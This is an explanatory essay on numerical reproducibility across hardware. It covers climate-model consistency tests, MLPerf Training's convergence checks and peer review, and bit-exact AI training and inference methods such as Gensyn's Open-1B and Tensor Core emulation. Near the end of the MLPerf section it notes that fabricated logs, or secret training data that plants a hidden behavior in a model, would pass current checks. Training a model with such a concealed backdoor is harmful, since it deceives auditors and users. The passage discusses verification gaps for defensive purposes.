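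Endianness is the order in which a computer stores the bytes of a number. A big-endian machine stores the most significant byte first, while a little-endian machine, such as an ordinary PC, stores it last. The four-byte integer 1 is therefore stored as 0, 0, 0, 1 on a big-endian machine and 1, 0, 0, 0 on a little-endian one. This makes no difference as long as a program reads and writes each number as a unit. But if it takes a number's bytes apart, or treats them as a different kind of number, it can get different values on the two machines. For example, reading the bytes 1, 0, 0, 0 as big-endian gives 16,777,216 instead of 1.

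Every copy of the model contained the faulty code, but it did no harm on the other machines, so tests on similar machines might never have revealed it. The episode also made it harder to dismiss Mira's second, narrower failure as a rounding difference.

### The fused multiply-add

The narrow failures may have occurred because the reference ensemble was too uniform, as all its runs came from one machine and one compiler. In *Towards characterizing the variability of statistically consistent Community Earth System Model simulations*, Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2016) therefore checked whether the test accepted small code changes that should not affect the climate, such as replacing divisions with multiplications. They recommended a larger ensemble with equal numbers of runs from three compilers.

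The same study traced the model's failure on Mira to a more specific cause, the use of FMA, an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. The model passed when the team turned FMA off.

FMA probably doesn't explain all three failures, because Eos was the same model of Cray as Edison, whose processors had no FMA instruction. Eos's failure may have had more to do with the narrow reference ensemble, though the published results do not settle this.

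FMA has since caused the same trouble on newer machines. Milroy and colleagues tested CESM for their 2018 paper on Cheyenne, NCAR's successor to Yellowstone, and on Summit, a cluster at the University of Colorado. Price-Broncucia and colleagues later tested a different atmosphere model, MPAS-A, on Derecho, which NCAR installed after Cheyenne. As before, each failure rate comes from 30 short runs:

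| Machine | Model | Failure rate with FMA | Failure rate without FMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | CESM | 92.2% | 2.1% |
| Summit | CESM | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| Derecho | MPAS-A | 88.37% | 0.10% |

The Cheyenne result isolates the effect of FMA less well than the others, because the team toggled a group of optimizations that includes FMA. CESM also failed the one-year test on Cheyenne and Summit with FMA on and passed with it off, so the difference extends beyond the first few simulated hours.

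The change in the model's arithmetic on Derecho was unintentional. MPAS-A's default settings disable FMA on Cheyenne, which produced the reference runs, but enable it on Derecho. A scientist who installed the model with the default settings on each machine would have had two versions that the test can tell apart almost nine times out of ten.

### Why FMA is different

Changing the compiler, the optimization level or the number of processors also changes the rounding, yet MPAS-A passed after all of these changes. They appear to act like the tiny temperature changes that distinguish the reference runs, sending the simulation along a different path from the same distribution. If FMA did only that, the model would fail about 0.5% of the time. The 88% failure rate means that FMA changes the distribution itself.

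*The Fused Multiply-Add and Global Atmospheric Models*, a study from the University of Colorado and NCAR, examines how FMA changes the distribution of the models' output. In 2025 Price-Broncucia and colleagues still described the exact mechanism as unclear.

The earlier example of a × a − p, where p is the rounded square of a, shows how FMA could have a systematic effect. Suppose a program branches on whether the result is zero. Without FMA, the result is always zero, even if a slightly different starting temperature changes a, because p changes to match. FMA usually makes the result nonzero, so the program usually takes the other branch. Runs without FMA would never show this behavior, no matter how many slightly different starting temperatures were used. Climate models contain many thresholds and many differences between nearly equal numbers, but it is not known whether this effect is why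 they fail.

Finding the responsible lines of code is a separate research problem. Ahn and colleagues describe a bisection search, which suits programs whose output does not vary chaotically. The programmer compiles half of the files with the old settings and half with the new ones, checks which half causes the difference, and divides that half again. If a single file is responsible, ten rounds are enough to find it among a thousand. For CESM, Ahn and colleagues instead combine the consistency test with an analysis of the code as a graph. Price-Broncucia and colleagues consider this significant progress but say it needs more work before modelers can easily use it.

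### Whether the Derecho result is an error

The argument for calling the FMA version correct is that it rounds less often, so in theory its results should be closer to those of exact arithmetic. Price-Broncucia and colleagues make this point themselves. The consistency test cannot refute it, because the test measures only agreement with Cheyenne. If NCAR had made the reference runs with FMA on, the version without it would presumably have failed.

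But fewer roundings do not guarantee a better simulation. In the example above, the programmer may have intended the difference to be exactly zero, but the more accurate instruction gives a nonzero result. Modelers also adjust uncertain parameters until the simulated climate looks realistic. If they did this with FMA off, the chosen values may partly compensate for the effects of the extra rounding, and a more accurate calculation could then match observations less well.

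The size of the effect matters more for most users. Price-Broncucia and colleagues compare enabling FMA in the compiler with changing a physical parameter by 1 to 10%. Climate scientists suggested parameter changes of about 5 to 100% for the 2015 tests, and modelers already used the resulting values in other configurations of the same model. By that standard, a projection of future warming made with FMA is as defensible as one made without it.

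Problems arise when scientists combine or compare runs from both versions. Suppose a group simulates a volcanic eruption on Derecho and compares it with older Cheyenne runs without one. If only the new runs used FMA, some of the difference would come from the arithmetic, and the group might attribute it to the volcano.

Whether these are "the same model" therefore depends on the purpose. They have the same source code and are meant to solve the same equations, but their output differs statistically. In practice, CESM's users treat the compiler settings as part of the model when they want to continue an existing set of runs. For example, in *pinatubo-LE*, an online discussion among CESM users (Rosenbloom and Levy, 2020), the advice was to turn FMA off on Cheyenne but not to worry about differences between Cheyenne and Yellowstone. Levy then looked for the compiler option that turns FMA off,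 but the model's settings did not seem to include it.

### EC-Earth in Reading and Barcelona

The European modelers who develop EC-Earth also needed to know whether a group could stop a simulation on one supercomputer and continue it on another without altering the simulated climate. Massonnet and colleagues therefore compared runs on a Cray in Reading with runs on an IBM machine in Barcelona. EC-Earth version 3.1 failed this comparison, and version 3.2 passed.

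The five 20-year runs on each machine started with sea surface temperatures that differed by about 0.0001 degrees. The Barcelona runs used the same five starting states as the Reading runs. Greenhouse gases and other outside influences stayed at preindustrial levels, so changes in them could not have made the simulated climates diverge.

The team measured how far each run was from a set of observations at every grid point, then combined the distances into one number for each of 13 variables. It did not compare the two machines' global averages because those can hide opposite changes in different regions. The observations were only a fixed reference, so it did not matter that they came from a later, warmer period. However, the method would miss a difference between the machines if one made a region one degree warmer than observed and the other made it one degree colder, because both would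 be equally far from the observations.

At least four of the 13 comparisons failed for version 3.1. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, this would happen by chance only 0.3% of the time. But the variables are related, so a single difference can appear in several of them. For example, a loss of sea ice also warms the air above it. The clearest evidence was the winter sea ice around Antarctica, which covered a much smaller area in Barcelona's runs than in Reading's.

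The team had a possible physical explanation for the difference. In the Barcelona runs, surface water was saltier across most of the Southern Ocean. Saltier water is denser, so it sinks more easily and mixes with the water below. Strong mixing can keep ice from forming in autumn and winter. The extra salt was present on the first simulated day, before the weather in the two sets of runs could have diverged much.

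The team suspected the undeclared array in the river runoff code, which controls how much fresh water enters the sea along the Antarctic coast. The bands of altered salinity near the coast and the compiler errors described earlier support this suspicion.

Other evidence does not fit so well. Salinity also differed far from the coast on the first day, too soon for coastal water to have traveled that far. The success of version 3.2 doesn't identify the cause either, because that version had a newer ocean model with 75 layers instead of 46, more detailed sea ice and a different way of connecting the ocean to the atmosphere. Correcting the array in version 3.1 and repeating the runs on both machines would have been a direct test, but Massonnet and colleagues don't report one. They say the differences in runoff still need investigation.

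The team could at least rule out one harmless explanation, that the two machines used different numbers of processors (598 in Reading and 512 in Barcelona). When it changed only how work was divided among processors on a single machine, it detected no change in the simulated climate.

### What five runs can detect

The failure of version 3.1 is stronger evidence than the success of version 3.2, because the test can easily miss a modest difference. For each variable, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares five numbers from one machine, one per run, with five from the other, so the gap it measures between the two cumulative distributions can only be a multiple of 0.2.

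If the machines do not differ, all 252 ways of ordering the ten numbers by machine are equally likely. In 2 of them, all five numbers from one machine are higher than all five from the other, and the gap is 1. In 18 more, one run is out of place, and the gap is 0.8. The false alarm rate is 2/252, or 0.8%, if the test requires complete separation, and 20/252, or 7.9%, if it allows one run out of place. No cutoff gives exactly 5%. With either cutoff, the test detects a difference only when the two groups hardly overlap.

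This explains why the test is reliable only for averages at least two standard deviations apart. More runs would help, but the number needed rises quickly as the difference gets smaller. For an ordinary comparison of two averages with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, each machine needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

runs, where d is the difference in standard deviations. A difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per machine, or 320 simulated years at EC-Earth's run length. Half a standard deviation takes about 63 runs, or 1,260 years.

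The test can detect smaller changes in temperature or rainfall than this suggests. The standard deviation here is the spread among 20-year averages, which is much smaller than the variation from year to year, so two standard deviations may be a small change in climate.

For the version 3.2 runs, the team used a compiler setting in Reading that follows all the rules of the IEEE standard, and one in Barcelona that relaxes some of them for speed while keeping the precision of the calculations. Compared with the relaxed setting, strict arithmetic made the model take 3.6% longer in Reading and 3.9% longer in Barcelona. These slowdowns are small compared with those for reproducible matrix multiplication, but strict arithmetic alone does not make results bitwise reproducible across machines. Because the two climates agreed, the team concluded that the strict setting was unnecessary for this comparison.

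That conclusion may not hold on newer machines. The processors in Reading and Barcelona were from Intel's last two generations without FMA, so the relaxed setting could not have introduced the instruction that caused the failures on Cheyenne, Summit and Derecho.

### How much the machine matters

Massonnet and colleagues recommend that modelers assume a model will give a different climate on a new machine until tests show otherwise. Earlier studies measured how large such differences usually are, and the largest study ran on volunteers' computers. Climateprediction.net distributed a climate model to the public so that scientists could run it thousands of times with different settings. According to openDemocracy, more than 100,000 people from 150 countries took part and completed over 70,000 simulations. At the beginning of 2005, the largest published ensemble from a comparably complex climate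 model had 53 simulations.

Knight and colleagues (2007) analyzed more than 57,000 runs in *Association of parameter, software, and hardware variation with large-scale behavior*. The runs differed in their starting conditions, in ten physical parameters, and in the volunteers' hardware and software. The team examined how these differences affected climate sensitivity, the eventual global warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide. Most of the parameters' effect came from a few of them. One, which controls how clouds mix with the surrounding air, was associated with 30% of the variation in sensitivity.

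The effects of hardware and software were detectable but small compared with those of the parameters. Knight and colleagues concluded that, across the wide range of systems in the study, scientists can treat a change of computer like a change in starting conditions. The EC-Earth paper instead lists the study among several that found the effects of hardware and software "not negligible" compared with uncertainty in parameters or starting conditions. For parameters, that conflicts with Knight and colleagues' own abstract, which is the better guide to what they found.

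Knight and colleagues' result is compatible with the failures on Derecho and in Barcelona. They measured one global quantity across thousands of computers, most of which were presumably working properly. The average effect can be small even if a few combinations of code and compiler have a large one, and someone moving a model to a new machine needs to know whether their combination is one of those few. The effect of FMA, which is comparable to a 1 to 10% change in one parameter, would also hardly stand out in an experiment that varied ten parameters across their plausible ranges.

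Hong, Koo and colleagues (2013), in *An evaluation of the software system dependency of a global atmospheric model*, ran one atmosphere model on ten computer systems with different processors or compilers. The results varied with the compiler, the optimization level and the library that handles communication between processors, mainly because the systems treat rounding errors differently. The team measured the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, and found that the spread among the ten systems grew with time. Chaos alone would produce such growth from rounding differences, so the growth does not show that any system produced a different climate.

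Telling the two possibilities apart can take a long simulation. Massonnet and colleagues cite a 2013 comparison by Servonnat and others, who ran a French climate model on several supercomputers. For variables such as surface pressure and rainfall, they needed at least about 70 simulated years to show that a run stayed within the reference's range. EC-Earth's five runs add up to 100 years per machine, but each lasts only 20, and NCAR's longest consistency runs last one year. Neither test would reveal a difference that takes 50 years to emerge, which might happen in the deep ocean.

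## How competing chip makers check each other's training runs in MLPerf

When climate modelers test a port, everyone involved usually wants the new machine to pass. MLPerf Training, by contrast, applies a statistical test among competitors. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, runs this benchmark to measure the speed of AI hardware. Each submitter trains a prescribed model on its own system until the model reaches a set quality, then reports how long that took. Submitters include chip makers, server makers, cloud companies and universities.

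A good score is valuable advertising. On November 16, 2026, the day MLCommons released the results of round v6.1, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) announced on NVIDIA's blog that the company had won every training benchmark. Google (2026) publicized ten results from the round the same day, some on its own Ironwood chips and some on NVIDIA's GPUs.

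These companies can't check each other's training runs by comparing results bit by bit. Their chips add numbers in different orders and may use different number formats. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* lists ten formats, from 64 bits down to 4, that submitters could use without special approval in an earlier round. Each run also shuffles the training data differently, so even two runs on one machine normally end with different weights, the numbers that a model learns.

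### Why a fast result can be suspicious

Leaving aside the time spent testing the model, the time to train is

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{samples needed}}{\text{samples per second}},$$

where a sample is one training example. The hardware and its software determine how many samples the system processes per second. The number of samples needed depends mostly on the training method, and partly on luck. A company that quietly changed the method so that the model learned from fewer samples would get a better time without having a faster chip.

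Samples per second would be a poor score by itself. Dell points out that a submitter can easily raise it by increasing the batch size, the number of samples the system processes before each update of the weights. Larger batches keep more processors busy, but the model then tends to need more samples to train.

MLPerf therefore measures the full training time and separately checks the number of training samples against the results of reference runs, which MLCommons calls reference convergence points (RCPs). These serve the same purpose as the reference ensemble in a climate test, except that a submission fails only if its model learns from too few samples, while using too many only worsens the submitter's score.

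### Who makes the reference runs

MLCommons sets up a task force for each new benchmark. According to MLCommons' checklist, the task force chooses the model, data and quality target, and decides which settings submitters may change. It then makes the reference runs with at least three batch sizes, normally one small, one very large and one in between. Members can suggest sizes that cover the systems they plan to submit.

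MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for benchmark developers, requires at least twice as many reference runs per batch size as each submission must contain, and every reference run must use a different random seed. A submission must contain 10 runs for most benchmarks, but only 3 for the largest language model because each run is so expensive. The reference runs must use 32-bit numbers or bfloat16, though submitters may use shorter formats.

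The choice of quality target affects how well the check works. Early in training, a model improves quickly but erratically. Later, it improves so slowly that a tiny gain in quality can require many more samples. The guide recommends a target just past the point where improvement slows, which runs with different seeds reach after similar numbers of samples.

Some of the reference results for round v5.1 show how strongly the batch size matters:

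| Model | Batch size | Average samples needed | Standard deviation | Runs per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 161,587 | 4,502 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 226,714 | 10,900 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 345,907 | 24,985 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,152 | 313,344 | 11,657 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,608 | 488,448 | 15,421 | 3 |

Both are language models from Meta, with about 8 billion and 405 billion weights. Raising the batch size from 16 to 128 more than doubles the number of samples the smaller model needs. A single limit for all batch sizes would therefore be far too strict for small batches or far too lenient for large ones.

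The reference is not entirely neutral. *Contributing* lists three NVIDIA systems and one with AMD chips as approved machines for reference code, but none with Google's chips. According to MLCommons' introduction to the Llama 3.1 8B benchmark, the task force wrote the code in an NVIDIA software framework and tested it on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs.

### A model that learned too fast

In October 2025, a participant with the username psyhtest, in *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, posted the output of MLPerf's automatic checker for a set of runs that had failed. The benchmark starts with random weights and trains the model until its prediction error on a fixed set of held-back text falls to 3.3. With a batch size of 32, the 20 reference runs had needed these numbers of samples:

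| Samples needed | Reference runs |
|---|---|
| 196,608 | 3 |
| 208,896 | 8 |
| 221,184 | 5 |
| 233,472 | 4 |

There are only four different values because the program tests the model at fixed intervals, here every 12,288 samples. The average is 215,040 and the standard deviation is 11,977.

The checker's output gives a minimum of 206,333 samples without naming the statistical test behind it. The number matches a one-sided t-test at the 5% level. Such a test asks whether one average is further below another than chance would readily explain. The checker appears to count 18 reference runs and 8 submitted runs, which is what remains of 20 and 10 after dropping the fastest and slowest of each:

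$$215{,}040 - 1.711 \times 11{,}977 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{18}+\tfrac{1}{8}} \approx 206{,}333.$$

The factor 1.711 is the value that the test statistic exceeds 5% of the time when there is no real difference, given this many runs. The square root allows for the uncertainty in both averages.

The submitted runs needed 180,576 samples on average, 16% fewer than the reference. The difference is nearly seven times its standard error, which is too large to be due to chance.

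Cheating isn't a likely explanation either. Psyhtest suggested lengthening the warm-up to match the reference runs. The warm-up is the opening phase, in which the program gradually raises the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Submitters are allowed to change it, so the submitted runs had probably just used better settings. The reference results for other batch sizes also make cheating less likely. Interpolating between the averages for 16 and 64 gives about 183,000 to 194,000 samples for a batch size of 32, depending on the method. By that estimate, the reference runs were unusually slow and the submitted runs were only slightly fast.

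Psyhtest listed two remedies: the submitter could deliberately make the model learn more slowly, or NVIDIA, itself a competitor, could supply new reference runs within days. MLPerf's schedule calls for reference runs twelve weeks before the submission deadline, and at least one team was already checking its results that week. The competitors had agreed on the test in advance, but they were still discussing a change to the reference data late in the round.

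### Small advantages and false alarms

A model can also learn a little faster than the reference and still pass. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, the official results page, states that results that converged in fewer epochs (passes through the data) than the reference "were normalized to the expected number of epochs". For example, a submission that needed 208,000 samples would pass the test above, but its reported time would be multiplied by 215,040/208,000, an increase of 3.4%, which removes the advantage of a lucky set of runs.

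This correction makes the check more useful than the threshold would be on its own. A 5% test will fail about one in twenty sound submissions whose models learn at the same rate as the reference, which is ten times the false alarm rate that NCAR's climate modelers aim for. But the consequences are mild, because the submitter can adjust its settings and try again before the deadline, and a smaller advantage brings a penalty of only a few percent.

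The test is much weaker for the largest model, because only one of three runs is left after the fastest and slowest are dropped. If the checker uses the same formula with six reference runs, a submission of Llama 3.1 405B with a batch size of 1,152 could need almost 10% fewer samples than the reference without failing, compared with 4% for the 8B model in the example. More runs would lower this limit, but every submission of the 405B model already required at least 256 GPUs.

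### Restricted settings and disclosed code

Submitters could easily defeat the convergence check if they could change whatever they liked. MLCommons designed the "closed" division for direct comparisons of hardware, so everyone in it must train the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, submitters may adjust only the batch size, the learning rate and the length of the warm-up. The "open" division allows different models and methods.

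Software checks the settings that each run records in its log. Hong, in *llama 3.1 405b compliance checker issue*, reported that it had rejected a run from the University of Florida in October 2025 because one number was off by exactly 1. The setting controls how many steps the program takes to lower the learning rate after the warm-up. With a batch size of 1,008 and a warm-up of 9,143 steps, the rule requires

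$$\left\lceil \frac{1{,}200{,}000 \times 1{,}152}{1{,}008} \right\rceil - 9{,}143 = 1{,}362{,}286,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The log showed 1,362,287. Hong thought the training itself was fine and asked whether the logging code had made an arithmetic error. One step in more than a million would hardly affect training, but whole-number settings have no rounding errors, so the checker can demand an exact match.

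A log contains only what the program wrote into it, so submitters must also disclose their source code. The 2024 version of MLPerf's submission rules requires enough code to reproduce the results and to verify how the training program prepares and orders the data, sets the initial weights, updates them and measures quality. However, the program may use closed-source libraries if customers can get them, so a reviewer may be able to run a rival's library but not read its code.

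In the main category of results, the hardware must also be for sale or rent, and at least one outside customer must already have received or rented it. A competitor could therefore obtain the same machine and repeat the run. Submitters can enter unreleased products as "previews", but they must later resubmit them as available products with equal or better performance. Otherwise MLCommons marks the preview result as invalid.

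### Competitors as reviewers

Submitters can inspect all of each other's code and results, which are not yet public, for about three weeks between submission and publication. Submitters are ranked by their number of results, and neighbors in the ranking are paired to review each other. Anyone who finds a violation files an objection that cites the lines of code, the rule and, where relevant, the part of the reference program that differs. Objections and any audit results are due at the end of the first week.

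The owner can accept an objection and fix the code. Otherwise a review committee tries to reach a consensus, and if that fails, the submitters vote. Each organization has one vote, which it may use even in its own case. The rules call this a "balance of interests" and describe it as a practical response to having competitors on the committee. The reviewers understand the technology and have a reason to look for mistakes.

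Review by competitors doesn't guarantee neutrality. A company and its subsidiaries share one vote, but its customers have their own. If several server makers submit systems with the same company's chips, they all benefit when those chips look fast. The rules provide no outside judge for disputes before publication, except to break ties. Officials can break a tie, and if none of them can or will vote, a random number generator decides.

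If the committee rejects a fix, it can ask the submitter to move the submission to the open division or withdraw it. The committee may waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2% and doesn't change how the submissions rank, provided the submitter corrects it next time. Two-thirds of the submitters can vote to exclude a submission they consider deceptive.

Submitters can also copy settings from each other. In the third week they must declare which settings they plan to borrow, and they can update their results before the final deadline. A company that finds better settings within the rules may therefore lose part of its advantage before the results are published, which helps keep the comparison focused on hardware.

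After publication, any member of MLCommons can still object if a violation improved a result by more than about 5%. At least four MLPerf chairs screen the objection, and if they accept it for review, they appoint an investigator with no conflict of interest. MLCommons keeps a public log of results it has modified or invalidated. But the committee's deliberations and votes are confidential, and it later deletes the private repository that holds the objections, so outsiders learn little about how often competitors accuse each other or who wins.

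### Logs instead of weights

MLPerf shows that rival chip makers can agree on a statistical test before seeing each other's results, and will accept it even though their hardware produces different bits. The agreement depends on favorable conditions. The model and data are public, competitors can inspect the code, and the companies return for new rounds year after year, so they have a reason to protect the benchmark's reputation.

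The chip makers check how quickly each other's models learn. A training submission consists of code, scripts, logs and system descriptions, but no trained weights. Two honest submissions can produce models that answer many questions differently, and both will pass if they reach the target after a plausible number of samples.

The test would also pass a fabricated log with plausible numbers. A competitor could check the log by running the disclosed code on the same kind of machine, but would have to rely on averages over several runs, because even a genuine run would not repeat exactly. These reruns could show that the reported speed was impossible, but if the speed was realistic, they could not show whether the reported runs took place.

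For the same reason, the check could not establish that a particular model came from a declared training run. If a company added a small amount of secret data to the declared data to teach the model a hidden behavior, the number of samples would look normal as long as the extra data hardly changed how fast the prediction error fell. Reviewers might find the secret data by reading the code, if the company had given them the code it really used. To detect the secret data from the model itself, they would need to compare its weights, or intermediate versions saved during training, with those from a rerun.

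## Exact matching in AI training and inference

Competitors in MLPerf don't compare weights, but several groups have recently tried to make AI programs produce bit-for-bit identical results, often with methods familiar to scientific programmers.

Without such methods, a change of chip can alter results that users see. Pazienza (2026), in *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, tested AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. For each random seed, the program generates five candidate structures and ranks them. With the same input, weights, seed and settings, moving from one generation of Google's AI chips to the next changed the top candidate in 18% of 300 predictions, while recompiling the program on either chip never changed it. This is probably because the best candidates often have almost equal scores, so a rounding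 difference can swap them, as it did with the weakest signals in Einstein@Home's lists.

The structures hardly changed. Changing the hardware switched the top candidate between correct and incorrect in 3 to 4% of predictions, while changing the random seed did so in about 10%. Five different chips agreed on nearly every prediction when the main part of the network ran in single precision and matrix multiplication used full precision. That may be enough for a biologist, but an auditor looking for deliberate changes would still have to explain the remaining disagreements.

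### One order on every machine: Open-1B

The most direct approach is to make every machine do the same operations in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn did this with Open-1B, a language model released in September 2026. Gensyn trained the model's 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 48 H100 GPUs for about 28 days. It published the data, the code, a checkpoint (a full copy of the model's state) for every 100th training step, and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and changing even one bit of the data almost certainly changes the hash.

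The arithmetic runs through Gensyn's RepOps library, which adds in a fixed order and never uses FMA. Where chips differ in what they support, the library limits them all to what the least capable one can do. For example, it makes every chip treat the numbers closest to zero as Apple's GPUs do. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the values don't depend on how many threads share the work.

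Even taking an average could give different results on different machines. To divide by a whole number, ordinary processors divide and round correctly, but NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, which can change the last digit unless the divisor is a power of two. Gensyn's cluster had six nodes, and six is not a power of two, so the team made every machine multiply by the same reciprocal.

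The training data must also arrive in the same order. Standard software distributes it in a way that depends on the number of GPUs. Open-1B's seed instead determines a single sequence of text passages, which the GPUs take in turn. With fewer GPUs, each would process more passages, but the sequence would stay the same.

In each training step, every GPU calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each weight, and the cluster averages the gradients. NVIDIA's communication library adds them in an order that suits the cluster. When the team added the same gradients on a single device, the result differed from the library's by about 1 part in 10^11, so they wrote a replacement that adds the gradients in a fixed order.

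An auditor can then replay a step on one machine:

1. Load a checkpoint and reconstruct the passages for the next step.
2. Calculate the gradients of all 48 GPUs, one GPU after another. For most of the training, each GPU processed six small batches of four passages and added up their gradients.
3. For each node, add the gradients of its eight GPUs in order and average them.
4. Combine the six nodes' averages in the same pairs as the cluster did.
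5. Update the weights, calculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

If g_0 to g_5 are the nodes' averages, the sum in the fourth step is

$$\big((g_0 \oplus g_1) \oplus (g_2 \oplus g_3)\big) \oplus (g_4 \oplus g_5).$$

The auditor's machine needs to store only a few partial sums at a time, but it does the work of the whole cluster. At the speed Gensyn measured on eight H100s, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and more than two years for the entire run. An auditor checking a step between two checkpoints may first have to replay up to 99 others, which would take about a day. Gensyn therefore hopes that many independent auditors will each check a few steps, much as BOINC's volunteers share a large calculation.

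### What Open-1B cost and what Gensyn tested

Fixing the order made training much slower. These are the speeds in tokens per second, without hashing, compared with PyTorch, a standard AI software library:

| GPUs | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 |
| 48 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 |

On 8 GPUs, PyTorch was 12 times as fast as the 16-bit version of RepOps and 6.8 times as fast as the 8-bit version, which Gensyn chose for the real run. On 48 GPUs, PyTorch was only 5.2 times as fast as the 8-bit version, partly because a slow network slowed PyTorch. Hashing added about six seconds per step and reduced the 8-bit version's speed to 169,400 tokens per second, or 15% of PyTorch's.

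The 8-bit format also affected the model's prediction error, which by the end of training differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit PyTorch model with the same design and data. For comparison, Open-1B's error was 2.6.

There is less evidence that the bits match than there is on speed. Technical problems split the run into seven segments. Each segment started from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, and the team used the hashes of those steps to validate the restart. This tests determinism only on Gensyn's own cluster. The audit software also supports ordinary processors, Apple chips and consumer NVIDIA GPUs, but Donaghy and colleagues don't report how many steps anyone has replayed on them or how long a replay takes. For now, the claim that a whole training step matches across hardware rests mainly on the library's design.

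Comparing hashes would also miss some faults. In an earlier attempt, a bug in the 8-bit code for attention (the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones) turned some gradients into zeros. A replay would have produced the same zeros, so the hashes would have matched.

Gensyn had reported much smaller slowdowns a year earlier in *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RepOps and a protocol for finding the first step on which two trainers disagree. When multiplying matrices, RepOps lets the GPU calculate the entries of the result in any order, but adds the products within each entry one by one. For large matrices, this took about 35% longer than PyTorch on one GPU model and 60 to 70% longer on another. Training a Llama model with a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and almost five times as long on an older T4.

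The two papers use different baselines. Arun and colleagues ran their tests in single precision on one GPU, against PyTorch in the same precision. Most AI training now uses 16-bit or shorter numbers, because GPUs have special matrix units that multiply them quickly. These units add products in an order that software can't change. The 16-bit version of RepOps probably can't use them, which would explain much of the factor of 12.

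Determinism on a single kind of hardware slows computation far less. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists a reported slowdown of only 2% for Megatron Core, a widely used training library. The Chinese company DeepSeek has also made the training of its V4 models deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026). For example, where GPU threads would normally add to one shared total in whatever order they finish, DeepSeek gives each part of the chip its own total and then adds those totals in a fixed order.

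Gensyn's method resembles what CERN did for SixTrack. Both teams looked for operations that gave different results on different machines and replaced them with ones that gave the same result. CERN had much stronger evidence that this worked, because volunteers ran more than a million jobs on different PCs. Gensyn has extended the idea to a parallel training run, including its data order and exchange of gradients, and made it possible to check each step separately.

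### Imitating another chip's rounding

A fixed order slows down computation for the company that trains or runs the model. The company could instead run its usual software at full speed and leave the checker to imitate its rounding. This approach has less precedent in scientific computing, since the climate and physics projects described earlier changed or tested their own programs but did not simulate another machine's arithmetic.

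The main obstacle is that NVIDIA doesn't fully document how its matrix units, called Tensor Cores, add and round. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked this out by testing the units with carefully chosen inputs. In their tests, each unit calculated 16 products for each entry of the result and added them to a running total.

To find the order of addition, the researchers gave some of the products large values that cancel and made the others tiny. If the unit adds the large values together first, they cancel exactly. If it adds them together with tiny values, rounding loses some of the tiny values. The researchers repeated this test for every possible group of products. NVIDIA's Ampere chips, such as the A100, add the running total and the first eight products together, then add the other eight. The newer Hopper chips, such as the H100, add all 16 products and the total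 in one operation.

Other tests showed how the chips round. One added the products 1, −1 and 2^-24 + 2^-25. Ampere chips returned 2^-24 because they cut off the 2^-25, which is too small to fit alongside the 1. Rounding this tie by the usual IEEE rule would have given 2^-23. Hopper chips also cut off extra digits, but they keep one more binary digit than Ampere chips. Two NVIDIA chips can therefore return different sums even when the software gives them the same numbers in the same order.

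Badash and colleagues then wrote a simulator that runs on ordinary processors and compared it with the real chips on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. The results matched bit for bit in tests covering the Ampere, Hopper and Lovelace generations and several 16-bit and 8-bit formats. However, the simulator, which the team had not yet tried to optimize, took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro. An H100 working at half its peak speed would take about 0.3 milliseconds, so the simulator is more than 100,000 times slower.

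### The library above the chip

To reproduce a real matrix multiplication, a simulator must model both the matrix unit and the way software splits large matrices into many small ones and combines the results. PyTorch usually leaves the splitting and combining to cuBLAS, a closed-source NVIDIA library that uses different routines for different matrix shapes.

Yang and colleagues recovered the order in which cuBLAS adds, again by using large numbers that cancel and a small one that may be lost to rounding. They then wrote open GPU code that adds in the same order. On a GB300, a recent NVIDIA GPU, they compared their code with cuBLAS on 110,813 random half-precision matrix shapes, using ten sets of random inputs for each. The outputs matched in every bit for all but 60 shapes.

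The 60 exceptions exposed a bug in cuBLAS. If both matrices contain only ones, each entry of the result should equal the number of products summed. For one shape with 8,648 products per entry, cuBLAS returned 8,640 because it left out the last eight. As with CESM's sea ice, testing whether two programs agreed revealed a mistake in a widely used one. The bug also creates a problem for auditors, since a correct rerun of an affected calculation would not match the original.

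For large multiplications, the imitation ran at 56 to 93% of cuBLAS's speed. When the multiplication was merged with the operation that follows it, the code ran at 95 to 168% of the speed of cuBLAS followed by a separate program for that operation, so it was faster in many cases. But the code runs on NVIDIA GPUs and relies on the chip's matrix unit for rounding, and Yang and colleagues have not measured whether the same order of addition gives the same bits on different machines.

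### Emulating a whole language model

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, went further and emulated complete parts of a language model on an ordinary processor. Cankaya works at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to make agreements between rival states verifiable.

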